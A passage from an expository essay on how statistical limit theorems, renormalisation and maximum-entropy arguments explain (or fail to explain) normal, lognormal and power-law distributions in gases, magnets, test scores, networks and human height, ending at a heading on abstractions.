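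As part of his sixth problem, David Hilbert asked mathematicians in 1900 to work out this transition from atoms to continuous matter. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), they had some success deriving fluid equations from Boltzmann's equation but could not derive Boltzmann's equation from colliding particles. Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that Boltzmann's equation holds for hard spheres, but only for a small fraction of the average time between collisions. Over longer times, repeated collisions might destroy the independence that the equation depends on.

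Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma removed this time limit in 2024 for spheres in open space, where particles eventually spread out and stop colliding. In *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025), they extended the proof to a periodic box, in which a particle that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite one. They had to prove that repeated encounters have a negligible effect on independence, because particles in a box keep colliding. They also completed the derivation from particles to fluids, obtaining the Euler equations for a compressible fluid and the Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations for an incompressible one.

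The proof, as Kenig (2026) describes it in *On particles and waves*, divides time into short layers and uses cumulants to track how far groups of particles have departed from independence. It writes each cumulant as a sum over possible collision histories. If the spheres have diameter $\varepsilon$, each repeated collision multiplies the number of possible histories by a power of $|\log\varepsilon|$, but it also multiplies their contribution by a positive power of $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the power of $\varepsilon$ outweighs the growth in the number of histories. For any group of up to about $|\log\varepsilon|$ particles, the joint distribution then differs from that of independent particles by at most $\varepsilon^\theta$, for some positive constant $\theta$.

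The theorem assumes that the spheres start in random, almost independent states and that the gas becomes extremely dilute as their number grows. In three dimensions, the derivation of Boltzmann's equation keeps $N\varepsilon^2$ fixed, so the fraction of space the spheres fill, proportional to $N\varepsilon^3$, shrinks to zero. This is a reasonable idealisation of air, whose molecules fill less than a thousandth of the space. The fluid equations must also have smooth solutions, and Bodineau and colleagues point out that compressible shock waves violate this condition.

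The proof for Boltzmann's equation also covers only a limited period. This period can grow as the spheres shrink, but only in proportion to $\log|\log\varepsilon|$, which is still about 3 when $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-10}$. One second in a real gas contains about ten billion collision times, so the theorem establishes what happens in the limit but gives no useful error bound for a litre of air over one second.

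Other mathematicians have examined the work closely. Bodineau and colleagues, who had spent years on the same problem, presented the 2024 proof at the Bourbaki seminar in Paris in January 2026. The 2025 extension was still a preprint at the time. The *Annals of Mathematics* has accepted the 2024 paper, and Deng received a Fields Medal in 2026, partly for this work.

*Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (Deng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) extends the 2024 result from perfectly hard spheres to particles that repel each other over a short distance, where three or more can interact at once. OpenAI had released a related proof in October 2026 for a class of forces that can include attraction. That proof applies in three dimensions and does not give a rate of convergence.

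Liquids are much harder to analyse, because their molecules are always close to their neighbours. Bodineau and colleagues write that deriving fluid behaviour directly from particles at ordinary densities is "far from being understood", and full proofs so far add artificial randomness to the particles' motion. Water still obeys the Navier–Stokes equations very well, so the loss of detail evidently extends well beyond the cases mathematicians can prove.

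### Summing, rescaling and repeating

Physicists use renormalisation to work out how a system behaves at larger and larger scales. For independent quantities with mean zero, it amounts to the central limit theorem in small steps. Each step adds neighbouring quantities in pairs and divides each total by $\sqrt{2}$ to keep the variance the same. Applying a step to two independent values from a normal distribution with mean zero gives a value with the same distribution, so that distribution is a fixed point of the procedure.

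To see what happens near this fixed point, take a normal curve with variance 1 and multiply it by $1 + cH_r(x)$. Here $c$ is a small number and $H_r$ is the Hermite polynomial of order $r$, which begins with $x^r$. The curve's Fourier transform changes from $e^{-s^2/2}$ to $e^{-s^2/2}[1 + c(is)^r]$. Adding two independent copies squares the transform, and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ replaces $s$ with $s/\sqrt{2}$:

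$$\left\{e^{-s^2/4}\left[1 + c\,\frac{(is)^r}{2^{r/2}}\right]\right\}^2 \approx e^{-s^2/2}\left[1 + 2^{1-r/2}\,c\,(is)^r\right] .$$

Each doubling therefore multiplies a small disturbance of order $r$ by $2^{1-r/2}$, which is the same decay that the cumulants showed for ordinary sums.

| Order $r$ | Feature it changes | Factor per doubling | Factor after 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean | 1.41 | 32 |
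| 2 | Variance | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Asymmetry | 0.71 | 0.031 |
| 4 | Tail weight | 0.5 | 0.00098 |

Physicists call a disturbance relevant if it grows, marginal if it stays the same, and irrelevant if it shrinks. Every disturbance above order two is irrelevant here. A non-zero mean is relevant, so we have to subtract the mean before adding.

When the parts interact, the calculation must also track their interactions. Hüttemann and colleagues describe a lattice of spins, tiny magnets that each point up or down. The calculation groups the spins into blocks $b$ spins wide, replaces each block with its rescaled average, and finds the interactions between blocks that give the correct probabilities. It then treats the blocks as new spins and repeats these steps.

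Each round divides the correlation length, the distance over which spins noticeably influence each other, by $b$. If this length starts at 100 spins and each block is two spins wide, seven rounds bring it below the width of one block. The blocks are then almost independent. Hüttemann and colleagues use this to explain why limit theorems for independent quantities work for most matter.

The exception is a system whose correlation length is infinite, since the length is still infinite after dividing by $b$. The correlation length becomes infinite at a critical point. Water reaches one at 374 °C under high pressure, when liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, and a magnet reaches one at the temperature where it loses its magnetisation. Bar-Yam (2016) explains in *Universality* that density fluctuations in the fluid behave like magnetisation fluctuations in the magnet, so the two systems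 map onto each other mathematically.

In such a fluid, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks to zero as roughly the 0.326th power of the distance below the critical temperature. The magnetisation of a magnet whose spins point along a single axis vanishes with the same exponent. Physicists call this universality. Systems with different parts can approach the same fixed point because their differences are irrelevant under renormalisation. Usually only two combinations of their properties are relevant.

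Hüttemann and colleagues caution that universality applies only very close to critical points, and that even there it doesn't cover every property. The critical temperature, for example, depends on the molecules, and is 31 °C for carbon dioxide. Most systems are nowhere near a critical point, so universality alone is a poor answer to Fodor's puzzle about money and the special sciences.

### A magnet in three regimes

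The Curie–Weiss model is a magnet simple enough to solve with little more than counting. It has $n$ spins, each $+1$ or $-1$, and every spin influences every other equally. If $S$ is their sum, the probability of any particular arrangement is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{S^2}{2nT}\right),$$

where $T$ is the temperature, in units that make the critical temperature 1. This formula favours arrangements in which most spins agree, especially at low temperatures. But there are far more arrangements in which the spins nearly cancel. Write $m = S/n$ for the average spin. The number of arrangements with average $m$ is roughly $e^{nh(m)}$, where

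$$h(m) = \log 2 - \frac{m^2}{2} - \frac{m^4}{12} - \dots$$

Multiplying this number by the probability of each arrangement gives

$$P(m) \propto \exp\left\{-n\left[\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)m^2 + \frac{m^4}{12} + \dots\right]\right\} .$$

**Above the critical temperature**, the coefficient of $m^2$ is positive and this term dominates, so the distribution of $S/\sqrt{n}$ approaches a normal curve with variance $T/(T-1)$. The variance is 2 at $T=2$ and 11 at $T=1.1$, compared with 1 for independent spins. Any two spins have a correlation of only about $1/[n(T-1)]$, so each spin's correlations with the other $n-1$ have a finite sum, as they did for the daily temperatures.

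**At the critical temperature**, the $m^2$ term vanishes. If we write $S = n^{3/4}x$, then $nm^4/12 = x^4/12$, and the limiting density is proportional to

$$e^{-x^4/12} .$$

With 10,000 spins, the standard deviation of the total is about 1,080, compared with 100 for independent spins. The total's distribution has a flatter top and thinner tails than a normal curve, with an excess kurtosis of −0.81. The quadratic approximation that produces a normal curve for independent sums fails here because its quadratic term is zero.

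The number 12 comes from the fourth cumulant of a single fair $\pm1$ spin. That cumulant is −2, and $-2/4! = -1/12$. If the spins were independent, it would not affect the limiting distribution of their normalized sum, but at the critical temperature it determines the limiting distribution.

Which details of the spins' distribution survive in the limit can depend on the distribution itself. Suppose instead that each spin, before interaction, is 0 with probability 2/3 and $+\sqrt{3}$ or $-\sqrt{3}$ with probability 1/6 each. The variance is still 1, but the fourth cumulant is now zero. The critical density becomes proportional to $e^{-x^6/120}$, and the total grows as $n^{5/6}$. In 1978, Richard Ellis and Charles Newman proved a theorem that covers both cases.

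Below the critical temperature, the coefficient of $m^2$ is negative and the distribution has two peaks, at the nonzero solutions of $m = \tanh(m/T)$. These are about $\pm 0.71$ when $T=0.8$. As $n$ grows, the average spin settles near one of the two peaks, each with probability one half. The mean of $m$ is zero, but a large magnet will almost never have an average spin near zero. Fluctuations around either peak are again approximately normal.

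To describe such a magnet, an observer needs to know which way it points as well as its temperature. Hüttemann and colleagues simulated a cubic lattice of spins that interact only with their neighbours, below its critical temperature. With 125 spins, the magnetisation reversed on average about every $10^{-8}$ seconds, converted into ordinary time. With 262,144 spins, they estimated that reversals would be several years apart. Step 1 of Millidge's argument therefore fails for one fact about the starting state, the direction of the magnetisation. Magnetic hard disks use similar long-lived directions to store data.

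Real magnets near their critical points don't follow the Curie–Weiss formula exactly, because their spins mainly influence nearby spins. On a two-dimensional square lattice with interactions between nearest neighbours, the total spin at the critical point grows as $n^{15/16}$ and has a different limiting distribution. Critical systems therefore add new distributions to the usual list of limits, and the distribution depends on the number of dimensions as well as the kind of interaction.

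### Which microscopic parameters remain detectable?

Renormalisation classifies features by how they change with scale. In 2013, Benjamin Machta, Ricky Chachra, Mark Transtrum and James Sethna calculated what this does to an observer's ability to detect them, in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*. They used Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in a parameter $\theta$ changes the distribution of the data:

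$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y\,|\,\theta)}{\partial\theta}\right)^2\right] .$$

With $n$ independent observations, no unbiased estimate of $\theta$ can have a variance below $1/[nI(\theta)]$. A parameter with very little Fisher information therefore takes a lot of data to estimate precisely.

The diffusion model consists of particles hopping along a line. Its seven parameters are the rates at which a particle stays put or hops one, two or three places to the left or right. After one step, an observer can measure all seven equally well by counting where the particles land. After many steps, three combinations of the parameters are much easier to detect than the rest. They describe whether the number of particles changes, how fast the particles drift and how fast they spread out. The other combinations affect the asymmetry and finer details of the distribution,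 and become progressively harder to detect.

The factor $2^{1-r/2}$ explains the pattern. If an observer records each particle's position after $t$ steps, the Fisher information about the $r$-th cumulant of a single hop changes roughly as $t^{2-r}$. Information about the drift grows in proportion to $t$, information about the spread stays the same, information about asymmetry falls as $1/t$, and information about tail weight falls as $1/t^2$. After 1,000 steps, the observer therefore needs about 10 times as many particles as after 100 steps to measure the asymmetry equally well, and about 100 times as many for the tail weight.

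Machta's group also studied the two-dimensional Ising model, a flat lattice of interacting spins, at its critical point. Its 13 parameters were a magnetic field and 12 strengths of interaction between nearby spins. With each round of coarse-graining, the observer saw fewer of the spins, spaced further apart. Two combinations of parameters, corresponding to the temperature and the magnetic field, remained almost as easy to detect, while information about the other combinations shrank with each round.

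These calculations give step 2 a precise meaning. A microscopic parameter survives if someone with only large-scale data can still estimate it. The calculations also show that which parameters survive depends on the data, since someone who watched individual hops could still measure all seven rates.

Later work has tied this loss of information more closely to renormalisation. In 2018, Archishman Raju, Machta and Sethna showed that coarse-graining preserves information about relevant parameters, while information about irrelevant ones shrinks at rates set by the renormalisation exponents. In 2022, Jordan Cotler and Semon Rezchikov showed that a standard continuous form of renormalisation follows the steepest descent of a relative entropy, if the distance between two distributions is measured by how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. This connection is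 much more general than the fall in relative entropy during ordinary addition.

All these results start from a coarse-graining that someone has already chosen. In 2018, Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel proposed a way to find one. For each block of spins, their method searches for the summary that shares the most mutual information with more distant spins. Mutual information is the relative entropy from the joint distribution of two quantities to the distribution they would have if independent, so it is zero when one quantity doesn't help predict the other. They trained a neural network on samples from the Ising model, and it recovered the kind of block average that physicists had been choosing by hand.

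Amit Gordon and three colleagues, including Koch-Janusz and Ringel, gave this approach a firmer basis in 2021. They showed that, in systems described by a field theory, compressing a region while keeping the most information about its distant surroundings selects the variables that are most relevant under renormalisation. This partly answers the complaint that maximum entropy constraints merely redescribe the data, because the method finds the surviving variables from correlations between different parts of the system, without first fitting a curve to their totals. However, it needs many samples of the detailed state, which physicists can simulate for a magnet but ecologists rarely have for a forest.

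## Do measured quantities follow these distributions, and do limit theorems explain it?

Nobody can derive exam marks, city populations or word counts from the behaviour of their parts the way mathematicians have for a dilute gas, so support for step 3 has to come from data. A good fit is not enough, because a quantity can follow a bell curve for reasons unrelated to adding up many small influences.

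### Reaction times and test scores

In 1873, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published an early, large test of the normal curve. On each of 24 days, an observer responded to a sharp sound about 500 times, and Peirce recorded the delays in thousandths of a second. He concluded that the delays roughly followed the normal curve.

*Note on C. S. Peirce's Experimental Discussion of the Law of Errors* (Wilson and Hilferty, 1929) reanalyzed Peirce's data and found that a normal distribution could not plausibly have produced the delays on any of the 24 days. On an average day, 5.6 delays were more than 3.1 standard deviations from the mean, where a normal distribution predicts about one. The most extreme were over 15 standard deviations from the mean. There were also between 4% and 94% more delays very close to the mean than a normal distribution predicts. The excess kurtosis of normally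 distributed delays should have stayed within a few tenths of zero, but it ranged from 0.9 to 143.9. A mixture of attentive and distracted moments could produce too many values both near the mean and far from it, as a mixture of calm and turbulent periods does in markets.

The daily averages also differed from each other by much more than 1.7 thousandths of a second, which is about how accurate each would have been if the delays had been independent draws from one distribution. Collecting more delays on the same day would therefore not have made the averages agree. Koenker (2009), in *The median is the message*, reanalysed the data again and also found a normal distribution implausible.

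Test scores don't fit the normal curve either. Micceri (1989), in *The Unicorn, The Normal Curve, and Other Improbable Creatures*, examined 440 distributions of achievement and psychological test scores, all from large samples. Every one differed significantly from the normal curve at the 1% level. According to Ho and Yu's *Descriptive Statistics for Modern Test Score Distributions*, Micceri classed 29% of them as moderately asymmetric and 31% as extremely asymmetric.

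The size of an asymmetry matters more than its statistical significance, because a large enough sample can reveal any departure from a limit. The total of 40,000 waits between the Geiger counter's clicks has a skewness of 0.01. The standard error of a sample's skewness is about $\sqrt{6/n}$, which is 0.003 for the 689,938 Texas pupils in Ho and Yu's largest sample. With a sample of that many such totals, a test at the 1% level would probably reject the normal curve.

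Ho and Yu therefore measured the size of the departures, in 504 score distributions from American state tests covering more than 31 million examinees. The shapes were similar across grades and subjects within a state but very different between states, which suggests that they depend heavily on how each state builds and scales its tests. All 174 distributions of raw scores had a longer tail on the low side, because the tests were fairly easy. If a pupil answers $i$ questions independently, each with a chance $p$ of being right, the skewness of the score is

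$$\frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{i\,p(1-p)}} .$$

For 50 questions with $p = 0.75$, the skewness is −0.16, and it would shrink towards zero on a longer test. Ho and Yu use a more realistic model, the beta-binomial, in which $p$ varies between pupils. With their settings, the skewness for the same average score is −0.86, and adding questions would not reduce it. All of a pupil's answers share one value of $p$, so they are not independent, and the distribution of their sum keeps the shape of the distribution of $p$.

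Smaller samples and bodily measurements look closer to normal. *Non-normal Distributions Commonly Used in Health, Education, and Social Sciences* describes a survey of 693 psychological distributions, of which 5.5% were close to normal, 74.4% deviated slightly or moderately, and 20% deviated more. *Is Middle-Upper Arm Circumference "normally" distributed?* tested data from 852 nutrition surveys and found no significant departure from normality in 319. More than half of the other 533 showed a strong preference for certain final digits, so some of the departure came from how people read the tape measures.

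### Normal or lognormal?

According to the philosopher Aidan Lyon's *Why are Normal Distributions Normal?* (2014), a 2001 survey by Eckhard Limpert and two colleagues found that all original measurements that fitted a normal distribution also fitted a lognormal one. The normal distribution fitted better only when someone had processed the measurements first, for instance by averaging them. Limpert's group argued that multiplication is more common in nature than addition. The speed of a simple chemical reaction, for example, depends on the product of the concentrations.

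However, a lognormal distribution with little spread is almost the same as a normal one, so it fits nearly as well wherever a normal curve does. In one of the survey's examples, the heights of 1,052 women, with a mean of 62.5 inches and a standard deviation of 2.4, fit both distributions equally well. A lognormal with that mean and spread has a skewness of 0.11, and its relative entropy to the normal curve is about $0.11^2/12$, or 0.001. Starting from even odds, someone would typically need to measure about 4,200 women before the evidence favoured the correct distribution by 100 to 1.

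Limpert's group also pointed out that a normal distribution gives some probability to negative values, which heights can't take. This objection is weak for heights, because zero is 26 standard deviations below the mean and the normal curve gives a negative height a probability of about $10^{-152}$. The choice between the two distributions matters much more for widely spread quantities such as incomes or mineral concentrations in rock.

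### Power laws under test

A power law appears as a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and for decades many researchers took a roughly straight line as sufficient evidence. A lognormal can look almost as straight. If its logarithm has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the slope of its density on such a plot is

$$\frac{d\log p}{d\log x} = -1 - \frac{\log x - \mu}{\sigma^2} .$$

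The slope changes by $2.3/\sigma^2$ for each tenfold increase in $x$. When $\sigma = 3$, that is only 0.26, which is hard to detect in a few hundred observations.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, applied stricter tests to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. They estimated the value above which a power law fits best, calculated how often a true power law would fit as badly by chance, and compared the fit with alternatives. The power law was plausible for 17 data sets and could be ruled out for seven. These are six of the 24:

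| Quantity | Observations | Used in the fit | Chance of so poor a fit | Power law or lognormal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in *Moby Dick* | 18,855 | 2,958 | 0.49 | Undecided |
| US city populations | 19,447 | 580 | 0.76 | Undecided |
| Solar flares | 12,773 | 1,711 | 1.00 | Undecided |
| Wildfires | 203,785 | 521 | 0.05 | Lognormal, weakly |
| Californian earthquakes | 19,302 | 11,697 | 0.00 | Lognormal |
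| Richest Americans' wealth | 400 | 302 | 0.00 | Undecided |

Clauset and his co-authors considered the power law truly convincing only for word frequencies, and even there the test could not exclude a lognormal. The power law covers only the largest 3% of cities. Neither it nor any of the alternatives fitted large fortunes well, which counts against the common view that they follow a power law.

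Errors in the exponent can also change which limit theorem applies. Earlier researchers had reported density slopes of 2.9 and 2.5 for citations to scientific papers, while Clauset's group found 3.16. A power law has finite variance only if its density slope is above 3, so the earlier estimates imply infinite variance and the new one implies finite variance. Totals of many independent citation counts would therefore approach a Lévy stable distribution under the earlier estimates and a normal distribution under the new one.

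The biggest argument has been over networks. In a "scale-free" network, the number of links per node follows a power law. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 927 network data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life. Only 4% met their strictest definition, which requires a plausible power law with a slope between 2 and 3 and that an alternative almost never fits better. Only 52% met their weakest definition, which requires that no alternative fits better than the power law in at least half of the graphs derived from a data set, even if the power law fits badly.

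*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) replied that these tests can reject genuine cases. A node in a finite network can have only so many links, so any power law must break down somewhere, and correlations between nodes can also cause false rejections. The paper checks whether the breakdown moves as expected in smaller samples of the same network, and finds that it does for many networks. It also cites work by Ivan Voitalov and colleagues, who allowed for deviations from a power law among nodes with few links and concluded that scale-free networks are "definitely not rare". This is a reasonable defence of a power law as a limit, but it doesn't show that a pure power law accurately describes real, finite networks.

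Recent studies have not settled the matter. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) remarks that the number of claimed power laws "keeps growing in defiance of systematic reviews". The outcome depends partly on the amount of data. In *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026), all eleven tests on Bitcoin data, including large snapshots of unspent coins, overwhelmingly favoured the lognormal over the power law. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) compared the two distributions on 1,598 episodes of revising text, which together favoured the power law by odds of only about 1.6 to 1.

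The range of the data also affects how closely estimates of the slope agree. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) compiled fits to 64 published data sets. Four estimates for one set of solar flares, whose sizes span a factor of at least 1,000, all lie between 1.70 and 1.83. Four estimates for the number of customers affected by power cuts, where the data span a factor of 30 to 250, run from 1.35 to 2.30. A pure power law has a finite mean only if its slope is above 2, so the highest of these estimates implies a finite mean and the lowest does not.

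A weaker claim, that large values are common in many systems, has held up better. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) examined systems built from reusable components, such as texts made of words and LEGO sets made of bricks. It found heavy tails in 84% of samples from physics preprints and 80% from mathematics preprints, but almost never in gene activity in the pancreas. More flexible relatives of the power law most often fitted the preprints best, so a single exponent is often not enough to describe the large values.

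### Species in a community

Ecologists have much more uniform data on how many individuals each species has. In 2016, Elita Baldridge and three colleagues compared four models on more than 16,000 communities of many kinds of organism. The log series, the negative binomial and a form of the lognormal adapted to counts fitted about equally well overall. The log series generally came out ahead once they accounted for its smaller number of parameters. The fourth model, a pure power law, usually fitted badly.

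This is some of the best evidence for step 3 outside physics, since one adjustable number summarizes communities as different as birds and trees well. *Invariance in ecological pattern* describes the log series as typical of large communities and a skewed lognormal as typical of small areas, but most single communities have too few species for curve fitting to tell the two distributions apart reliably.

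### Bread, steel and human height

Textbooks commonly explain bell curves with the central limit theorem. Lyon argues that many of these explanations are false or unsupported, because nobody has checked the theorem's conditions. He grants that the theorem probably explains why sample averages are normally distributed, since researchers design samples to be independent and then add them up.

In one popular example, a baker makes 100 loaves from the same recipe, and their weights supposedly follow a normal curve because many small errors add up. The ingredients can have different average weights, because we can subtract the averages and add up the errors. The errors can also have different variances under the Lindeberg version of the central limit theorem, as long as none dominates. But if the baker weighs everything precisely except the flour, the flour error will dominate. Suppose it has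 a standard deviation of 20 grams, and all the other errors together have a standard deviation of 5 grams. Flour then accounts for 94% of the variance, and if its errors are spread evenly over a range, the loaves' weights will have an excess kurtosis of −1.06, not far from the −1.2 of a uniform distribution.

Lyon adds that a loaf has only about six important ingredients and losses, too few for a theorem about infinitely many to apply. This part of the objection is weaker, because in his own illustration the sum of four uniformly distributed quantities is already close to normal, with an excess kurtosis of −0.3. The sum of six errors of similar size would be close enough to normal for most purposes.

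The strength of a steel part is a harder case. An engineering textbook attributes the supposed bell curve in strength to the percentages of manganese, chromium and other elements, the heat treatment and the machining. Lyon objects that these quantities have different units, so they can't be added to give a strength. They can't be multiplied to give one either.

They can still make additive contributions if they vary only slightly. Let the strength be a smooth function $f$ of measurable factors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with averages $\bar{x}_i$. Close to those averages,

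$$f(x) \approx f(\bar{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_i - \bar{x}_i) .$$

Each term in the sum is a change in strength, whatever the factor's units, so Lyon's point about units does not rule out explaining strength as a sum of effects. The approximation fails when the factors vary widely. If strength were the exponential of a normally distributed factor, its skewness would be only 0.15 when the factor's standard deviation was 0.05, but 1.75 when it was 0.5. Lyon's more basic complaint still stands, because the textbook neither identifies enough factors nor shows that they are independent and similar in importance.

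### Do the effects of genes add up?

Human height is the classic example, and geneticists have studied its causes in detail. The textbook explanation writes a person's height as

$$H = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n + W,$$

where $x_i$ is the effect of one pair of gene variants and $W$ covers everything else. Lyon replies that genes regulate one another, so there may be no such thing as the separate effect of each pair. He compares them to the authors of a Wikipedia article. If one author writes a false line and another replaces it with three correct ones, the final length isn't the sum of two independent contributions. Grouping the genes that interact might restore independence, but in a densely connected network the groups could become so large that a few of them dominate.

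This argument runs together two kinds of dependence. The theorem needs the variants that people inherit to be statistically independent, which is roughly true for genes on different chromosomes, even if those genes interact strongly in the body. Interaction is a threat to addition instead. But if $g_i$ is the pair of variants that a person has at one place in the genome, and these are independent across places, the genetic part of height always splits into

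$$G = \mu + \sum_i a_i(g_i) + \text{interactions}, \qquad a_i(g_i) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid g_i] - \mu .$$

Here $a_i(g_i)$ is the average difference in height, in centimetres, for people with that pair. These terms are independent, so the central limit theorem can apply to their sum. They are also uncorrelated with the interactions, so the variances add, and the interactions can make heights depart much from a bell curve only if they account for a substantial share of the variance.

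Interactions between genes can account for a small share of the variance even when no gene has an effect on its own. Suppose two variants each occur in half of all people, independently, and add one centimetre only when both are present. The variance is 3/16 cm², and additive terms account for two-thirds of it. If each variant occurs in 90% of people, additive terms account for 95% of the variance.

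The genetic evidence supports the textbooks fairly well. In 2022, Loïc Yengo and colleagues linked 12,111 variants to height in a study of 5.4 million people. Together these variants account for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, or roughly 0.003% per variant, and no common variant comes close to dominating. In 2021, Valentin Hivert and colleagues analysed 70 traits in 254,679 people in Britain. On average, the additive effects of common variants accounted for 20.8% of the variation, and interactions between the two copies of the same gene accounted for only 0.1%. Their estimate for interactions between different genes was 5.5%, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Sizeable interactions are still possible, though nothing yet suggests that they dominate.

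Lyon also notes that about 20% of the variation in height is not genetic, and that nobody has shown this part to be normal. But this part, $W$, hardly needs to be normal for height to be close to normal. If $W$ is independent of the genes and supplies a fifth of the variance, it contributes only $0.2^{3/2}$, or about 9%, of its own skewness to height. Even if $W$ were as skewed as the waits between clicks, it would add only 0.18 to the skewness of height.

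Sex is the one dominant factor in height. Men are on average about 13 centimetres taller than women, and the standard deviation within each sex is about 7 centimetres. In a population with equal numbers of both, sex alone accounts for 46% of the variance, and the combined distribution is noticeably flatter than a normal curve. Within each sex, the central limit theorem explains the shape better than Lyon allows, although the textbooks he quotes did not establish this.

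### Explaining a pattern without its causes

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for the underlying causes at all. In *Statistical Autonomous Explanations and the Patterns of Nature*, Travis Holmes and André Ariew summarise and revise an account that Ariew developed with Yasha Rohwer and Collin Rice. On this account, a scientist checks that a population meets a few minimal conditions, such as independent random sampling and a large number of trials, then applies a statistical law to deduce the pattern without describing any particular causes.

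Their main example is Galton's question about why the distribution of heights stays the same from one generation to the next. Tall parents have children who are on average closer to the mean, which might seem to make everyone more alike over time. In modern notation, if $X$ is how far a parent's height is from the mean and $X'$ is the child's deviation, then

$$X' = rX + E,$$

where $r$ is below 1 and $E$ is independent variation. The spread stays constant if the variance of $E$ is $(1-r^2)$ times the variance of $X$. With $r = 2/3$, new variation must supply five ninths of the variance in each generation. If $X$ and $E$ are both normal, $X'$ is normal too, with the same mean and variance, and the argument never mentions a gene.

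Ariew, Rohwer and Rice see this as an advantage. A list of actual causes would explain only how one population reached its distribution, while the statistical explanation also covers the many other sequences of events that could have produced the same result.

But the meter that halves its reading and then adds or subtracts 0.5 follows the same equation, with $r = 1/2$, and its readings settle into a flat distribution. The two cases differ in $E$, which is a single coin toss for the meter and the combined effect of many small influences for height. Galton's explanation therefore depends on height having many causes, none of which dominates. It does not depend on most other causal details, such as which genes are involved.

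The account works best for genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is. Suppose half of a population's gene copies are of one variant, and the next generation is a random sample of them. In a population of 50 people, with 100 copies, the variant's share will typically change by 5 percentage points; in a population of 5,000, by 0.5. These figures follow from the sample size and would be the same for beetles or barley. The calculation uses only the formula for the variance of an average, so it would hold even if the changes were not normally distributed.

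### Replacing addition with maximum entropy

Holmes and Ariew accept Lyon's criticism of the central limit theorem, mainly because ingredients such as salt and water don't vary by the same amount. But Lyon had already pointed out that the Lindeberg version doesn't require this, so they concede more than they need to. They replace the theorem with Frank's version of maximum entropy, but the meter is a counterexample to that too.

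Lyon had suggested a similar approach more cautiously. Engineers who design a process for making steel parts choose a target strength and how much variation to accept, which fixes the mean and the variance. They don't care about anything else, so the process may drift towards the most disordered distribution that meets those two requirements, which is the normal one. Natural selection might fix the mean and variance of height in the same way. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require knowing how the factors combine.

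However, the rest of the distribution isn't random just because engineers don't care about it. If a furnace's temperature drifted steadily from one end of its permitted range to the other before each reset, the strengths of the parts could be spread almost evenly. Their mean and variance would still be fixed, so engineers would have no reason to object.

Lyon also points out that Frank's 2009 account leaves out lognormal distributions. Holmes and Ariew list the lognormal among the distributions that maximum entropy can handle, and it is easy to derive by fixing the mean and variance of $\log y$ and measuring randomness on the logarithmic scale. But Lyon was asking why selection should fix the variance of the logarithm of height instead of height itself. The difference is too small to matter for height, but it is large for incomes or species abundances, where most of the explanation lies in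 the choice of scale. In *Maximum Entropy Explanations in Biology* (2013), Lyon also doubts that an observer's information could explain anybody's height.

Holmes and Ariew's treatment of earthquakes has a similar weakness. The Gutenberg–Richter law relates the number $N$ of earthquakes of at least magnitude $M$ to two constants:

$$\log_{10} N = a - bM .$$

In active regions $b$ is often close to 1, so earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. Since magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the shaking, the frequency of earthquakes follows a power law in the size of the shaking. Holmes and Ariew explain this by two conditions, that magnitude and frequency have a functional relationship and that the relationship is the same at every scale. But a relationship that is the same at every scale is a power law, so the conditions restate the pattern. The pattern is also inexact,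 since a power law with a cutoff fitted the Californian data that Clauset's group tested far better than a pure one.

### From pattern back to process

Scientists often reason in the other direction, from a familiar curve to the process behind it. Lyon considers whether a normal distribution might at least be good evidence that the central limit theorem's conditions hold, and answers by citing Frank's 2009 paper. Frank wrote that when many processes lead to one pattern, a match "only restricts the underlying generative processes" to that broad set, and that nobody knows all the processes that lead to a normal curve.

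Bayes' rule makes the point exact. For two possible mechanisms $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid A)}{P(\text{data} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} .$$

If both mechanisms lead to the same distribution of independent observations, the middle ratio is 1. The data then don't change the odds, even with a million observations and a perfect fit.

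Network researchers ran into this problem with preferential attachment, a process in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Because this process produces a power law, many researchers took power laws as direct evidence for it. Broido and Clauset point out that several other mechanisms also produce power laws, so the number of links per node is a weak guide to how a network grew. In ecology, neutral theory assumes that individuals of every species have the same chances of reproducing and dying, while maximum entropy models don't. *Invariance in ecological pattern* reports that both fit the abundance data well, so the fit can't show that species are equivalent. The same problem arises in genetics, where two genes that act only in combination can produce mostly additive variation.

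If many mechanisms lead to the same distribution, a person can use its parameters without knowing which mechanism is at work, and that is much of what makes a summary useful. This helps Millidge's argument, but it also makes a good fit poor evidence that steps 1 and 2 describe how the distribution came about.

To find the mechanism, researchers need data for which the candidate mechanisms predict different results. Preferential attachment implies that a node with 100 links gains new ones about ten times as fast as a node with 10, and dated records of a growing network can be used to check this. An ecologist can follow marked individuals for several years to see whether some species survive better than others. The daily averages of Peirce's reaction times show the observer speeding up sharply after the first day, slowing down until the 17th and then improving again, a pattern that a histogram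 hides.

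## Why would a few parameters make a useful abstraction?

Step 4 of Millidge's argument is that if a system follows one of the familiar distributions, whatever mechanism produced it, people can use the distribution's parameters to answer many of their questions about the system. The parameters aren't enough to answer all of them, so Millidge defines an abstraction in terms of the questions people must be able to answer with it.

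### Queries and leakiness

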